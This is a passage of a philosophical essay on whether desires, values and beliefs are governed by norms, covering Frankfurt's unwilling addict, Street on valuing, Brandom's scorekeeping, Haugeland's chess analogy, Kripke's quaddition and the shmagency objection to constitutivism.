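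A better reply to the squash player example is that hitting his opponent might look good to the player even though he judges that it would be terrible, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. On this reply, the thesis is about how things seem to people, not what they conclude.

This reply depends on what "seeming good" means. If it means only feeling drawn towards something, the man with the radios may also see turning them on as good, but then the thesis only redescribes being disposed to act. If it involves some thought about what is worth having, he remains a counterexample. Young children are counterexamples too, as J. David Velleman objected, because they want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting.

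Even if every desire involved such an appearance, it would not follow that desires are subject to a norm. When a driver seems to see a puddle on a dry road, the appearance is misleading, but she has not done anything she ought not to do. Most adult desires probably come with some idea of what would be good about satisfying them, but this is better treated as a typical feature of human desire than as a condition every desire must meet.

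### Wanting the means

Many philosophers think that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't, a doctrine Fehige describes in *Instrumentalism*. If they are right, a norm for desire would have to concern how a person's desires and beliefs fit together. The obvious candidate is that someone who wants an end should want the means to it.

Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, discusses Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to that. Her desire to exercise is instrumental, which for Cox means only that another desire and a belief about means rationally explain it. Michael Smith makes the stronger claim that Jane's desire to exercise is just her desire for health and her belief about exercise, standing in a suitable relation, and not a further state that they produce.

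The usual argument for Smith's claim is that if Jane wants to keep her health, believes that exercise is a means to it and is fully rational, then she must want to exercise. The best explanation of this "must" is supposed to be that her desire to exercise consists of her desire for health, her belief about exercise and her full rationality. Cox rejects the argument, developing an objection that Amy Kind made to a similar one about self-knowledge. "Fully rational" might mean that Jane conforms to every principle of rationality, including one that tells her to want the means. In that case she wants to exercise, but this desire is part of what makes her conform, so her conforming can't be part of what makes up the desire. Cox compares this to paying taxes. Anyone who has fully conformed to the law by the end of the year has paid her taxes, but the payment is part of what makes her conform.

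Alternatively, "fully rational" might mean that Jane is disposed to conform and that nothing prevents her. But a disposition can fail to show itself even under the right conditions. At most, the laws of nature guarantee that it will, and the argument needs a stronger kind of necessity. Adding that Jane's disposition does show itself brings back the first difficulty, because its showing itself consists partly in her coming to want to exercise.

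Cox thinks a different argument does support Smith. If Jane learns that exercise does nothing for her health, and she wanted it only for that, she stops wanting to exercise. Smith's view predicts this, since the desire can't outlast the belief that is part of it. On the rival view, her other mental states caused a separate desire. That desire might last only as long as they do, but this is an extra assumption. We would also expect the dependence to fail now and then, leaving people with stray desires for means to ends they had given up. According to Cox, nobody has observed this. He gives less weight to two other considerations, that Smith's view requires fewer mental states and that a separate desire to exercise would be redundant, because a rational person with Jane's other states is already disposed to exercise.

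The claim about stray desires is less secure than Cox suggests. A man might save for years to buy a house, give up on the house, and find that he still wants to save. Cox could say that the man now wants the money for its own sake, so his desire is no longer instrumental. That may be true of him, but if we reclassify every desire that outlasts its end, we rule out stray desires by definition.

Cox treats Smith's view as an empirical hypothesis that a sufficiently advanced cognitive science could test. The view concerns what a desire consists of and implies nothing about what anyone ought to want. If desiring an end and believing that some means would achieve it were enough for wanting the means, there could be no norm requiring people to want the means, because nobody could violate it. But Smith also requires the desire and the belief to be suitably related, and Cox allows that Jane may not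 want to exercise at all if she is less than fully rational. Jane could therefore violate such a norm, which is most plausible in its wide-scope form.

It is harder to say whether this norm applies to desires because they are desires. The best case for a constitutive standard again comes from function. If Papineau is right that desires are for bringing about results, the neighbour's desire for milk has failed if she stays at home when the shop is open and nothing is stopping her. This supports a modest version of claim (2), on which the standard applies to a desire together with the beliefs around it. It doesn't support claim (3), because a dog that wants the food in the cupboard and knows how to open the door falls short in the same way if it just lies there, and the dog has not accepted any norm.

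### The unwilling addict

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always gives in. By Stalnaker's definition he wants the drug, and he may want it more than anything else. But it would be odd to say he values it. Philosophers have explained the difference between wanting and valuing in at least four ways.

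David Lewis argued in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wants to be rid of his desire for a drug therefore doesn't value the drug. Lewis preferred to analyse valuing in terms of desire because he thought that if valuing were just a belief, nothing would explain why it is always a favourable attitude.

A second case of Frankfurt's is a problem for the simplest version of Lewis's account. To understand his patients better, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. He desires to desire the drug without valuing it. Lewis could exclude this case by requiring that the person want the desire for its own sake. Frankfurt distinguishes between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to move you to act. Neither the doctor nor the unwilling addict wants to act on a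 craving for the drug, but the addict does want to act on his desire to stay clean. Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, but wanting a desire to move you to act can also serve as an account of valuing.

Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the addict's craving doesn't show what he values, it is unclear why his wish to be free of it should, since he could have acquired that wish with as little thought. Watson proposed that a person's values are what he judges, in a cool and honest moment, to make for a good life. The addict judges that staying clean makes for a good life and taking the drug doesn't. The squash player sees no value in hitting his opponent, however strong the urge.

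All these accounts give the right answer about the unwilling addict, so we need to change the case to choose between them. Suppose that after many relapses he loses heart. He still sincerely judges that staying clean would be better. But he feels no pleasure at the thought of a week without the drug and no regret when he takes it again, and his judgement doesn't affect how he plans his days. On Watson's account he still values staying clean. It seems more accurate to say that he used to value it and now only believes it is valuable.

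Samuel Scheffler explains the difference in "Valuing" (2010). On his account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being liable to various emotions about it, regarding those emotions as appropriate, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. The disheartened addict has only the belief. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* discusses Elizabeth Anderson's related view that valuing a person or thing begins with positive emotions, but that these count as valuing only if they are governed by standards for what one notices, feels, considers, wants and does. For example, parents who love their children are proud when the children do well and alarmed when they are in danger.

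Scheffler's account seems the best of the four, although it may require too much of small children. A toddler who screams when someone washes her blanket has strong emotions about the blanket, but probably no opinion on whether those emotions are appropriate. We can say that she loves the blanket and leave open whether she values it.

The choice between these accounts affects claim (3). Lewis and Frankfurt use only desires, so on their accounts someone could value a thing without accepting any norm. On Scheffler's account, a recovering addict who values staying clean thinks that a relapse would merit regret and that an old friend's habits are a reason to avoid the friend's parties. He must therefore accept some standards in order to value staying clean. But these are standards for how to respond to drugs and parties, and he may have no view about how a person's values ought to fit together.

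### Getting to Rome without a plane

Sharon Street has a stricter view of what valuing requires. According to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, she equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it, and she thinks such judgements motivate people by their nature. She also holds that valuing an end involves taking oneself to have a reason to take the necessary means.

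Street's example is someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. Suppose her mother is dying there. She agrees that flying is the only way to arrive in time, and then says she has no reason to get on a plane. She means that nothing at all counts in favour of flying, not that her fear of flying outweighs the reason or that she can't afford a ticket. Street thinks nobody can make all three judgements at once in full awareness. If the woman seems to make them, she has not really judged that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, so on Street's view she doesn't value getting there.

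Street treats ignorance differently. Suppose the woman wrongly thinks an overnight train would get her there in time. She may well deny that she has any reason to fly, but Street says she has one by her own standards, because her judgement about Rome commits her to whatever means are necessary. On Street's view, nobody can value an end and, in full awareness, see no reason to take the only means to it. This is a condition of valuing rather than a norm, because nobody can breach it. But people can be mistaken about what their values commit them to, and then they fall short of a standard set by those values.

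Fear is a harder case than ignorance. Suppose the woman has packed a bag, rings the hospital every hour and cries when nobody answers. She is terrified of flying, and when a friend offers to buy her a ticket she says, "There is nothing to be said for getting on a plane." It is hard to believe that she doesn't value being with her mother. Street could reply, perhaps rightly, that fear keeps her from being fully aware of what she is saying, or that deep down she does see a reason to fly. But if we call people fully aware only when they draw the conclusion, Street's claim is true by definition, and we can't use it to work out who values their ends.

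It is better to say that this woman values being with her mother and is reasoning badly. Her grief, her phone calls and her packed bag are what we expect of someone who values being there, and a single failure of reasoning doesn't outweigh them. In this she resembles the beginner at chess. A second woman makes the same three statements but hasn't packed, doesn't ring the hospital and never mentions Rome again. Like the window dresser, she is a different case, because she doesn't value getting there, whatever she says. Her denial that she has a reason to fly is a small part of the evidence for this.

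*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives another reason not to let incoherence cancel a judgement. Its objection concerns Street's constructivism, her theory of what makes it true that someone has a reason. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person because the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of constructivism that ties reasons more closely to what any agent must will.

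Suppose that a man in a café judges that he ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also that he ought to choose the salad over the soup, knowing that he can't have both. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes Street as holding that the two judgements conflict so directly that he has not really made either. But on her theory his reasons come from his judgements, so unless some other judgement of his gives him a reason, he has no reason to have the soup or the salad. This is hard to accept if both are cheap, filling and nice. It would be more natural to say that he has some reason to have each and is confused about how they compare.

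Street offers a way to settle some conflicts between judgements. In one of her examples, a woman, named Beth in the Harvard handout, judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the judgement about living a long life prevails because Beth holds it more deeply, meaning more strongly and closer to the centre of what she values. This doesn't settle the conflict for the man in the café, who may hold his two judgements equally weakly.

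The handout raises a more basic question about how Street gets from valuing to reasons. Suppose the woman judges her brother, and not herself, to have conclusive reason to get to Rome. If she knows that flying is his only way there, she must also judge that he has a reason to fly. So by her lights he has one, but it doesn't follow that he does, because she may be wrong about him. The handout concludes that getting from "By my lights, I have a reason" to "I have a reason" also takes a further assumption about what people's reasons depend on. An account of what it is to value something doesn't provide that assumption.

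### Ann's calculator

Street also discusses Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street says that Ann does have a reason to buy one, and that this follows from within Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, accept that Ann has this reason but deny that this follows from her point of view. When Ann works out what to do, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons. She begins with a plan to count blades of grass and a belief that a calculator would help. If she reasons well, she ends with a plan to buy one. "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" is a remark about this reasoning and not a step in it, just as "This proof is valid" is not a line of the proof it describes.

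Street could instead start from a general truth about valuing, add that Ann values counting grass, and conclude that Ann has a reason to buy a calculator. Schwartz and Velasco reply that this would be theoretical reasoning about Ann, which anyone could do, whereas constructivists wanted to derive reasons from practical reasoning like Ann's own.

They propose their own definition. In its strict form, someone ought to do something if she does it in every possible world in which all her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans. Suppose that Ann plans to count the grass, and believes that she can buy a calculator and that she can't count the grass without one. In every world in which these beliefs are true and she carries out her plan, she buys a calculator, so she ought to buy one. The condition for having a reason is weaker. Someone has a reason to do something as long as it makes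 something she values more likely. For example, someone who wants to get to Amarillo, far to the north, has some reason to start walking north, although it would be much better to drive.

R. Jay Wallace has argued that constructivists must explain why principles such as "Take the means to your ends" have authority. Schwartz and Velasco, as constructivists, reply that this principle needs no authority of its own. Whether one plan follows from others is a non-normative fact about possible worlds. If Ann leaves the shop without a calculator, she violates the norm that she ought to buy one, but she doesn't also violate a norm to take the means to her ends. They compare this to a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The tortoise then asks for another such premise, and so on without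 end. People can reason correctly without first accepting a principle that they should.

The strict definition goes wrong when someone's plans conflict. Suppose the man in the café plans to have the soup, plans to have the salad, and rightly believes that he can't have both. There is no possible world in which his beliefs are true and he carries out both plans. For any action, it is then trivially true that he performs it in every such world, so the definition implies that he ought to perform every action. Schwartz and Velasco also offer a looser version that ranks options by how well they satisfy a person's values. If the soup and the salad tie for first, he ought to have one or the other, which is the right result.

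If they are right about how Ann deliberates, Street's account of valuing is too demanding, because it equates valuing with a judgement about one's reasons. Ann can value counting grass, and take the means to it, without ever thinking about reasons as such. Scheffler's account allows this, because it requires a disposition to treat certain facts as reasons rather than a judgement about reasons. Ann has that disposition if she gets up in the morning because a patch of lawn is still uncounted. The account also requires her to regard some of her emotions as appropriate, such as her dismay at losing count. So she accepts standards for how to respond to grass and to mistakes in counting it, and in that sense claim (3) is true of her, but she need not accept any rule about means and ends.

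## The view that thinking is taking part in a rule-governed practice

Ann has to accept some standards to value counting grass. The strongest form of claim (3) implies that she also has to accept some to believe that the lawn needs mowing, which is much less obvious. On this view, only someone who takes part in a practice with rules has any thoughts, much as only someone who is playing chess can castle. The view comes mainly from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who worked it out in the 1950s. Robert Brandom and John Haugeland later developed it in different directions.

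Brandom motivates the view with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may identify red things as reliably as a person does, but few people would say it thinks that something is red. Brandom's explanation is that nothing follows from the squawk for the parrot. A person who says "That's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured, and knows that it can't also be green all over.

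This doesn't yet show that norms are involved, because the person might differ from the parrot only in what she is disposed to infer. Sellars and Brandom think dispositions are not enough. People are disposed to make bad inferences as well as good ones, and we can't tell which are mistakes just from a list of the inferences someone tends to make.

### Sellars's regress

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars begins with a difficulty for the view that speaking a language is following rules. Suppose a rule of English permits people to call red things "red". A child might do this by accident, but to follow the rule, it seems, she has to understand it, and so has to understand the words that express it. If understanding those words also consists in following rules, she has to understand further rules first, and so on without end, so she could never learn her first word. Saying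 that she grasps the rule in thought rather than in words doesn't help if thinking is also following rules.

One way out is to say that the child doesn't follow rules and only behaves in regular ways that happen to fit them. Sellars thought this would make her too much like the parrot, so he looked for something between following rules and happening to fit them. His example was the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to flowers. No bee intends to perform the dance, but it is no accident that the turns and wiggles make up a dance, because natural selection favoured bees whose nervous systems produced the whole pattern. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed.

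For a child, adults take the place of natural selection. Sellars later explained this by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. That a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour is a rule for its owner to follow, by winding and adjusting it. Similarly, children ought to respond to red things by saying "red", and their parents follow this rule by praising them when they get it right and correcting them when they don't. The child doesn't have to understand any rule at first, but once she has learned enough to correct other people, she can follow rules in the full sense.

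A language learner has to master three kinds of transition. She learns to say "This is red" when she sees something red, to go from "This is red" to "This is coloured", and to pick up the red ball after saying "I'll pick up the red ball". Sellars held that a word's meaning is its role in such transitions. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. In chess, a player makes a move by changing the position on the board, but it is less clear what a speaker changes by saying that a ball is red.

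### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of every player's commitments and entitlements, including her own. A speaker who is committed to a claim has to defend it against objections or take it back. Being entitled to a claim means having adequate grounds for it. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom says that the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge.

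Claims affect the score in several ways. Someone committed to the claim that a ball is red is also committed to the claim that it is coloured. Dark clouds may entitle someone to say that it will rain without committing her to saying so. Someone committed to the claim that the ball is red all over is not entitled to the claim that it is green all over. Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

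Suppose Rosa is looking for a ball in a shed while Tom and Priya wait outside. Rosa calls out, "The ball is red." Tom says to Priya, "So it is coloured," and Priya asks, "Why do you say so?" The table shows the score Priya keeps.

| After the remark | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| "The ball is red" | Committed to its being red, and so to its being coloured. Entitled to both claims, since she can see the ball. | Not committed to anything about the ball, but entitled to repeat what Rosa said. |
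| "So it is coloured" | No change. | Committed to its being red and coloured. Entitled to both claims on Rosa's word. |
| "Why do you say so?" | No change. | Still committed to both claims, but has to show that he is entitled to them. |

Tom's remark doesn't change Rosa's score, because she was already committed to the ball's being coloured, whether or not this had occurred to her. Priya can tell from his "so" that he is relying on what Rosa said, so she counts him as committed to that too. Priya's question doesn't change his commitments, but it puts his entitlement in doubt. He can answer that Rosa says the ball is red and that anything red is coloured, which leaves Rosa to defend the claim that the ball is red.

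Priya then points out that the only light in the shed is a red bulb, which would make a clear glass ball look red. Rosa and Tom both lose their entitlement to the claim, but they remain committed to it until they take it back. If Rosa carries the ball into the daylight and it still looks red, they both regain their entitlement.

Brandom allows people to be entitled to many claims by default, until somebody has a good reason for doubt. Priya therefore couldn't undermine such a claim just by asking "Why?" over and over. Her remark about the bulb does give a good reason for doubt, and the others could ask her to defend it in turn.

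On this account, when we say that Rosa believes the ball is red, we attribute a commitment to her. The account fits less well with the case of Oscar, the safety engineer in Stich's example, whose data entailed an equation that nobody could yet derive from them. He was committed to the equation in Brandom's sense, but he didn't believe it in any sense that would help explain what he did. Brandom therefore distinguishes the commitments a person acknowledges, which explain actions, from those that merely follow from the acknowledged ones.

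It is also unclear to what extent commitment is normative. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2021) argues that this comparison can't be right and doubts that commitment is normative at all. One difficulty is that anything obligatory is normally also permitted, whereas people are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to, as Rosa was after Priya mentioned the bulb. Laurier proposes explaining inference as a relation between entitlements and acknowledgements of commitments. The score would still be partly normative, but part of it would record only what people acknowledge, which looks like an ordinary psychological fact.

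Priya relies on her own view of what follows from what when she adds "coloured" to Rosa's list. This doesn't establish claim (1), because she could also keep score by rules she rejects. The scorekeeping theory supports claim (3) more strongly, because it treats Rosa as a player who makes moves and answers for them.

### A pawn on the back row

Unlike a football match, a conversation has no official score. Priya and Tom each keep their own, and the two may disagree. Haugeland thought that no account based only on how people treat one another's performances could explain how thoughts can be about things that don't depend on us. If everyone in a village greets strangers by bowing, that makes bowing the right greeting there. But everyone in the village can be wrong about whether the animals on a distant hill are deer. Brandom would answer that any scorekeeper can judge that everyone else is committed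 to something false. This explains how one villager could accuse the others of a mistake, but Haugeland wanted to know how the villagers could find out from the animals that they were all mistaken.

Haugeland approached the question through chess in *Having Thought* (1998). Suppose a player sees a white pawn on White's own back row. White's pawns start on the second row and never move backwards, so something is wrong. Perhaps the piece is a bishop, or a child has been playing with the set. The player has what Haugeland calls mundane skills, such as recognising pawns and rows, and constitutive skills, which she uses to judge whether what she has recognised accords with the rules. She uses mundane skills to see both that the piece is a pawn and that it is on the back row, and these two findings conflict only because of the rules.

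She discovers her mistake only because she insists on the rules. She looks again and, if the piece really is a pawn, tries to find out how it got there. If pieces kept turning up where they couldn't be and nobody could explain it, she would have to give up the game. Someone who merely shrugged at the pawn would, like the window dresser, have only carved pieces of wood in front of her. For Haugeland, pawns and moves exist only for people who insist on the rules in this way.

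He thought that the same holds for thoughts about ordinary objects. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains the argument with a walker who takes a distant animal for a deer and, when she gets closer, for a cow. So far nothing makes her first judgement a mistake, since by "deer" she might mean anything that is a deer or a distant cow. But if she is committed to the standard that deer don't turn into cows, her judgements conflict, and since she keeps seeing a cow from close up, she has to give up the first one. She must not drop the standard as soon as her observations conflict with it, or it could never reveal a mistake.

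Haugeland thought that a commitment like this requires caring how things turn out. In 1979 he had made the point about AI, complaining that "computers don't give a damn". According to Penguin's description of *Giving a Damn* (2016), a collection of essays about his work, he held that caring is essential for having a mind. He also had other objections to the programs of that period, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. In an interview, Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he says that their inability to deal with perception and sophisticated skills was more telling than the explosion in the number of combinations they had to search. That objection is to one way of building machines, whereas the complaint about caring would apply to any machine to which nothing mattered, which may or may not include today's language models.

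Insisting on standards may not require caring about them. A tournament official who finds chess tedious may enforce every rule because he is paid to. Haugeland could answer that the official cares about his wages, and that a machine cares about nothing. But the argument about deer and cows required only that the walker keep checking her judgements against one another and not give up the standard too easily. It didn't require anything to matter to her, so the claim about caring needs a separate argument.

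*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes constitutive standards too strict. He accepted that, strictly speaking, there are no illegal chess moves. If rationality constitutes belief in the same way, there are no irrational sets of beliefs either, yet nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs. The beginner who slid her bishop along a row suggests a less strict version of his view. Players insist on the rule by taking such moves back, not by denying that they happened. Similarly, someone could have inconsistent beliefs as long as she treated an inconsistency as something to correct when she noticed it.

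Even this commitment to consistency is too strong if it applies to every set of inconsistent beliefs. A historian who has written a long book may believe each statement in it, because she has checked them all. She may also believe that at least one is false, because books that long contain errors. She knows these beliefs can't all be true, but she seems quite reasonable in keeping them all.

If thinking is like chess, it is also hard to see how the standards themselves could be mistaken. Suppose we are committed to the standard that cats are animals, and then discover that every cat that ever existed was a robot. For Haugeland, this would show that there had never been any cats and that we should stop thinking in terms of them. It seems more natural to say that there are cats and that we were wrong about what they are. We would still be thinking about cats after changing our minds about them,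 whereas FIDE would be changing the game if it let pawns move backwards.

### Regress or idleness

So far we have assumed that rules could give thoughts their content. In a well-known example from 1982, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When she wrote "+", she may have meant addition. Or she may have meant an operation ⊕ that Kripke called quaddition:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and *x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise.

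All her past answers fit both addition and quaddition. If she meant addition, the answer to "68 + 57" is 125, and if she meant quaddition, it is 5. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules inspired Kripke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes those remarks to show, more generally, that a list of the facts on which meaning depends, such as how people have used a sign, leaves meaning completely indeterminate unless we add a principle connecting those facts with meanings.

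A normativist might say that the woman means addition because she is following the rule for adding. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argued in 2009 that this answer faces a dilemma. If following the rule requires having it in mind, she already has a thought whose content is the rule, and we need another rule to explain why that thought is about addition. If she can follow the rule without having it in mind, we need to know how following it differs from behaving as if she did. A planet moves in an ellipse without following a rule to do so. If nothing more is true of the woman, calling her a rule-follower only labels a regularity in her behaviour and explains nothing.

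They also have a version of the regress for belief. Swindlehurst's *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations* targets the view that a mental state counts as a belief only if certain norms guide it. Suppose the norm of believing in line with the evidence guides the neighbour when she sees the light and concludes that the shop is open. If being guided by a norm is like acting for a reason, she must want to comply with the norm and believe that this conclusion would comply. But a norm must have guided that belief too, so she needs a further belief about how to comply with that norm, and so on. She would have to form infinitely many beliefs before she could form one. This is consistent with norms guiding some beliefs, such as those people form after careful thought, but the normativist needs them to guide every belief.

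Brandom accepts that a regress follows if every norm has to be a stated rule. His solution is that some norms are implicit in what people do. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf of the right kind. Nobody has stated this rule, but the others beat anyone who tries to enter without one. In doing so, they treat the attempt as wrong, without needing to have a rule in mind.

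This partly answers the charge of idleness. If one group's members all happen to carry leaves and another group beats anyone who doesn't, only the second seems to have a norm. But the beatings don't determine exactly what the norm is. If everyone has so far brought either an oak leaf or no leaf at all, the beatings fit both a rule that allows any leaf and a rule that allows only oak. Likewise, if teachers have never marked a sum with numbers as large as 57, their marking fits more than one rule for such sums.

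Brandom adds that people can also be wrong to beat someone, so the beatings have norms of their own. He thinks we cannot fully describe the practice at any level without normative terms. This avoids the regress of stated rules, but only by assuming that there is a right and a wrong way to carry on the practice. Someone who wondered why the woman means addition and not quaddition learns that it would be wrong for her to answer 5, but that is what they wanted explained. The dilemma therefore succeeds against the claim that rules explain content. Norms and contents may still always occur together, with neither explaining the other.

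*Rules Regresses* treats the argument as having the same pattern as Wittgenstein's, and finds the situation slightly more complicated than a choice between regress and idleness. Sellars's account of training may be one complication. When a child first learns to add, the rule is in her teacher's mind and not in hers, but it still helps to explain why she writes 125, so it is not idle. But the teacher must already have thoughts, so the account explains how people pass thoughts on, not how thoughts first arose. If we go back to creatures that nobody taught, the explanation has to be natural selection, as with the bees, and then their states get their content from a function, not a rule.

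A normativist can also escape the regress of motivations by denying that norms have to guide anyone, but this replaces claim (3) with claim (2).

### Dogs, infants and the parrot again

Sextus Empiricus tells a story about a hunting dog that comes to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. According to Sextus, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus said that the dog in effect reasons that its prey went one of three ways, and not the first or the second, so it must have gone the third. We don't have to credit the dog with this argument to think that it believes its prey went down the third path. That belief explains why it doesn't stop to sniff. But the dog has never given anyone a reason and can't challenge or defend a claim.

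Experiments suggest that infants can also work things out by elimination. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months scenes with two objects whose tops looked alike. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one object, leaving only its top visible. When the infants saw which object was left, they could work out which one was in the cup, and they looked longer if the other one came out. Longer looking is indirect evidence and doesn't show exactly what the infants had concluded, but the simplest explanation is that they expected a particular object. At 12 months, infants can't yet say why they expect anything.

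Cases like these suggest another explanation of what is missing in the parrot, which is that its squawk makes no difference to anything else it does. Suppose a second parrot flies to red fruit because red fruit has usually been ripe, and stops visiting one tree after finding its red fruit sour. This parrot uses colour as evidence and responds to new information, which on Flores's account is what belief requires. It is a much better candidate for having beliefs about fruit than the first parrot, although it has no more idea of what it is to be committed to a claim.

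Brandom can reply that animals have beliefs only in a derivative sense, because people who play the game of giving and asking for reasons attribute beliefs to them. But wolves were tracking deer long before anyone could interpret them, presumably in the same way they do now. If attributing beliefs to a wolf helps us predict where it will go, something about the wolf must explain why.

One might instead count infants as participants because adults keep score for them, but what an infant expects doesn't seem to depend on how anyone treats her, the way membership in a club can. A mother who says "You thought it was under the cup, didn't you?" treats her daughter as a player, and in time the girl becomes one. But if two infants expect the same object and look equally surprised, and only one has a mother who talks like this, it is hard to believe that only that infant had an expectation.

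Sellars later allowed that animals represent the world, and that natural selection could produce such representations without language. Haugeland came to reserve the phrase "authentic intentionality" for the kind of thought that requires commitment to standards. Both moves replace the strongest form of claim (3) with the narrower claim that some kinds of thought require participation. Thinking that a bishop is badly placed requires some grasp of chess, and thinking that a friend had no right to say something may require some grasp of the practice of giving reasons. The practice also lets people do things with their beliefs that animals cannot. When Priya asks Tom why he says that the ball is coloured, he can defend what he said, take it back, or ask her why she doubts it.

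## Whether being bound by a norm gives a reason to follow it

Suppose Priya shows Tom that the ball is made of clear glass, and he replies that he has made a mistake by the rules of believing but sees no reason to care about those rules. Insisting that the rules apply to him wouldn't help, since he admits that they do. He is asking question (4), whether the fact that a norm requires something is itself a reason to do it.

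The best-known attempt to answer this kind of question is constitutivism about action, which holds that some norms bind us because they are constitutive standards of acting.

(A) Acting has constitutive standards.

(B) We cannot avoid acting.

(C) If a standard is constitutive of something we cannot avoid doing, we have a reason to meet it, whatever we want.

(D) So we have a reason to meet the standards of acting, whatever we want.

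Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman defend different versions of (A). For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, which she calls self-constitution, and this involves following two of Kant's principles. The hypothetical imperative is to take the means to our ends, and the categorical imperative is to act only on principles we could make into universal laws. People often follow these principles imperfectly, in which case they still act, but less well. If Korsgaard is right, some moral requirements are standards of acting.

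Velleman thinks every action comes partly from a drive to understand oneself. Suppose a man who thinks of himself as a vegetarian is hungry and sees sausages and beans on a menu. Either would satisfy his hunger, but if he ordered the sausages, he would find his behaviour puzzling. By Velleman's standard, ordering the beans is the better action because it makes more sense to the man.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, identifies two objections to constitutivism. Some critics doubt that the nature of agency is rich enough to yield any definite norms. Others think that agency is no more binding on us than a game.

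### Playing without caring

David Enoch made the second kind of objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). In a passage quoted in Hanson's *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* (2025), he imagines that you find yourself playing chess. You don't care about the game or who wins, and you have no reason to care. A theorist then tells you that trying to checkmate your opponent is constitutive of chess. Enoch thinks you could reasonably ignore this when deciding what to do. The father who is trying to lose to his daughter could ignore it too.

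Enoch thinks agency is no different. If Korsgaard tells someone that he isn't acting unless he aims at constituting himself, he can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim and performs "shmactions" instead of actions. To show that he has gone wrong, it seems, constitutivists need to give him a reason to be an agent. But if that reason doesn't come from the nature of agency, then agency is not the ultimate source of our reasons, contrary to what they claim.

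Enoch adds that a standard doesn't gain authority just because we can't avoid the activity it belongs to. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, gives the example of someone who invents a game of stealing food from children and then can't stop playing. Some thefts are better moves than others by the standards of the game, but he has no reason to steal anything. If so, (C) is false as it stands, and constitutivists have to say what is special about acting.

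### Asking whether to leave

Ferrero answers that agency is inescapable in a way that no game is, even a game that someone is forced or compelled to keep playing. He takes agency to be the capacity to shape what one does in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. It has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because playing chess, starting a game and giving one up are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection, because anyone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, and so is already exercising agency. A chess player, by contrast, can put the game aside while she considers whether to go on with it.

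People can still stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, and sometimes they do so on purpose. But someone who decides to take a sleeping pill has weighed her reasons and chosen a means to an end, so she follows the standards of agency until she loses consciousness. There could also be creatures that are wholly indifferent to reasons, but they wouldn't ask for a reason to be agents. If one of them happened to make the sounds "Why should I be an agent?", Ferrero says, it would threaten constitutivism no more than a trained parrot would.

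Enoch suggests that a shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, as people sometimes do in games. Ferrero replies that someone who plays chess at gunpoint, and would make an illegal move as soon as it helped, is only pretending to play. This standard is too strict for chess, since a cheat who moves his bishop to a square of the wrong colour is still playing. But Ferrero doesn't need the claim about chess, because pretending to do something is itself an action, so someone who only pretends to be an agent is still an agent.

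Ferrero thinks that we can ask whether we have a reason to be agents only as agents, and that the answer depends on what the standards of agency turn out to be. He doesn't claim that the answer must be yes. In his example, a woman who discovered that she had no reason to be an agent ought to stop responding to reasons at once, but any step she took to stop would itself be a response to the reason she had just discovered. Ferrero suspects that this makes it doubtful whether anyone can sensibly ask for a justification of agency as a whole.

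Enoch replied in a later paper that it doesn't matter who asks for a reason to be an agent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers, because writing them corrupts the mind. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, other people still shouldn't write papers. Likewise, the demand for a reason to be an agent might be legitimate even if nobody could make it without acting. Ferrero objects that this philosopher challenges paper-writing from the inside, and that Enoch gives no reason to think agents can't answer a challenge to agency from the inside.

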